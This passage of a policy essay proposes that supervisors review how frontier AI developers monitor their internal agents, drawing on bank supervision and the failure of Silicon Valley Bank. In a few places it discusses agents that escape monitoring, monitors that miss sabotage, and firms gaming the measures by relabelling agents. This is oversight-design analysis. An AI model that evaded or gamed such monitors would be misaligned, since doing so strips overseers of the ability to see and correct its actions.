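AI systems can also change faster than older banking models. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how a bank's traditional scorecard applied the same weighted factors for long periods, so supervisors could inspect it and trust the result for some time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Britain's survey of financial firms runs every two years, and a developer that starts using a new model internally every three months would go through eight between editions.

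There is also no agreed standard for adequate monitoring of an AI agent. Bennett notes that finance and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and that frontier AI has none. But Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly either and rely on substitutes such as its capital, and that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. The share of agent activity that a developer monitors would be a similar substitute. It is less well tested than bank capital, but a regulator could start collecting it before experts agree on how to measure safety itself.

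American bank examiners already have some guidance on agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has published a framework for evaluating how banks use AI that covers risk tiers, human oversight, performance monitoring, testing and records for auditors. The minimum standards for frontier developers' internal controls are still to come, so an examiner may have clearer instructions for questioning a bank about an agent than anyone has for questioning the company that built it.

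Finding qualified inspectors may be the hardest problem. Wills acknowledges that governments often won't match the industry's salaries, but hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some people anyway. That may be enough for a small team. Tarullo thinks AI may eventually be the best hope for improving bank supervision, and software could help search millions of agent records. But if the supervisor rented that software from a developer under review, that developer would be supplying the tool used to inspect it.

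Parts of a thematic review would be easier at frontier developers than at banks. AI agents can leave a complete record of what they do, while much of what bank staff decide is never written down. Inspectors can also plant the same harmless breach at every developer and compare the responses. They could hardly ask several banks to make the same bad loan for a similar comparison.

### Silicon Valley Bank

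Supervisors can identify a problem correctly and still act too late. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank depended heavily on uninsured deposits and on customers in the technology sector, and it had removed some of its protection against rising interest rates. After rates rose and the sector slowed, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023. California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

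The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own conduct after the bank failed. Its *Key Takeaways* reports that in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. They issued no formal finding on this until November 2022, and the bank failed before they had finished lowering the relevant rating. *Key Takeaways* calls the supervisory approach "too deliberative" and says staff kept gathering evidence while they sought consensus.

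From 2019 the Federal Reserve issued 54 formal findings to the bank and its parent company. When the bank failed, 31 warnings about its safety and soundness remained unaddressed, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve (2023)). Yet examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, despite the weaknesses they had identified (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)).

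The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had been assertive enough, but mostly about compliance processes and immaterial risks. The association has an interest in lighter supervision, but its point about priorities is a good one, because a board that receives 31 warnings of equal status can't tell from them which problem could destroy the bank.

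The causes remain in dispute. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and a policy shift towards less assertive supervision. In September 2026, the initial findings of a new external review instead blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff, rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. These findings assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews and do not yet offer new insights (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Senators had already questioned the independence of the consulting firm that conducted the review because it appeared to have ties to a former Federal Reserve official who designed the 2019 deregulation (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But both reviews agree that the supervisors were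 slow to decide.

A review of frontier developers should therefore set a deadline for action in advance. In the invented example, the supervisor might give the developer 30 days to monitor the maintenance agents or stop using them. It could extend the deadline, but a named official would have to sign the extension and publish the reason. The supervisor would also publish the date it first raised each weakness, so that outsiders could see how long both the supervisor and the developer had delayed.

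Fixed deadlines have a drawback. Tarullo argues that attempts to direct supervisors' work can discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful. A 30-day limit on every gap might push staff to spend their time on unmonitored office assistants. A better rule would apply the deadline only to agents that can alter training, security or the monitor itself, and leave the rest to the supervisor's discretion.

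### Objections and replies

The United States has a weak legal basis for a review like this. Kolt and colleagues could cite an executive order by President Biden that required reports on training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wills's plan would need a new law. The FTC's general studies are slow, and California receives only developers' summaries of their own risk assessments.

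A voluntary version could start sooner. Embedded assessors could use the same unit and definitions at each company, which would at least make their results comparable. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers make an upfront payment and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Brundage and colleagues propose building audit requirements into government purchasing and having auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. These incentives might work on companies that want government contracts. They would probably do little to sway a developer that sells nothing to the government and already ignores voluntary surveys, so a complete review would still need compulsory powers.

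Developers will object that inspectors could leak trade secrets. To check this control, inspectors need records of what agents did and whether the monitor saw it, but not a copy of the model or details of how the company trains it. They could examine the records on the company's premises or on its secured devices. The records may still reveal research plans, and a supervisor that holds them becomes a target for hackers, as Wills warns. Inspectors could reduce both risks by leaving the raw records with the developer and taking away only the results.

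A company that knows the questions in advance can prepare for them. Bennett argues that predictable reporting is easier to game. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, changed the assumptions behind its own models when they showed too much risk, instead of fully addressing the risk. A developer might similarly relabel its unmonitored agents as ordinary scripts, or move their work into a category with a better average.

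The supervisor can respond by keeping the measures fixed and varying the checks. It needs the same definitions every quarter to see whether monitoring is improving, but it doesn't have to tell developers which hours inspectors will sample or which breaches they will plant. Comparing the listed agents with computing records would reveal some of the relabelling. It would not reliably expose a company determined to deceive inspectors, because even AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

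Supervisors who work closely with a few rich firms are at greater risk of capture, which means coming to favour the companies they oversee. Wills's remedies, which Bennett quotes, include moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining one issue across several companies. A thematic review does the last of these, and a team that has just seen good monitoring at one developer is less likely to accept excuses at another. The other remedies have drawbacks in such a small field. Rotation sends a supervisor who knows one developer's secrets to oversee a competitor, and a long wait before returning to industry will put off some of the few qualified people.

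A good score may also reassure people too much. A monitor can check every action an agent takes and still miss sabotage, and planted breaches test only the kinds of misbehaviour that inspectors have thought of. Tarullo expects bank supervision to fail badly occasionally, even under leaders who believe in it, and there is little reason to expect better from a new agency with a harder subject.

This is a stronger reason to limit what the supervisor claims than to avoid measuring. The supervisor could report that a developer monitored 99% of its coding agents' work between April and June and detected all five planted breaches, without calling the developer safe. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions they depend on change. If the developer started using a new model on 1 July, the supervisor would mark the April to June figures as out of date until it had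 checked the monitoring again.
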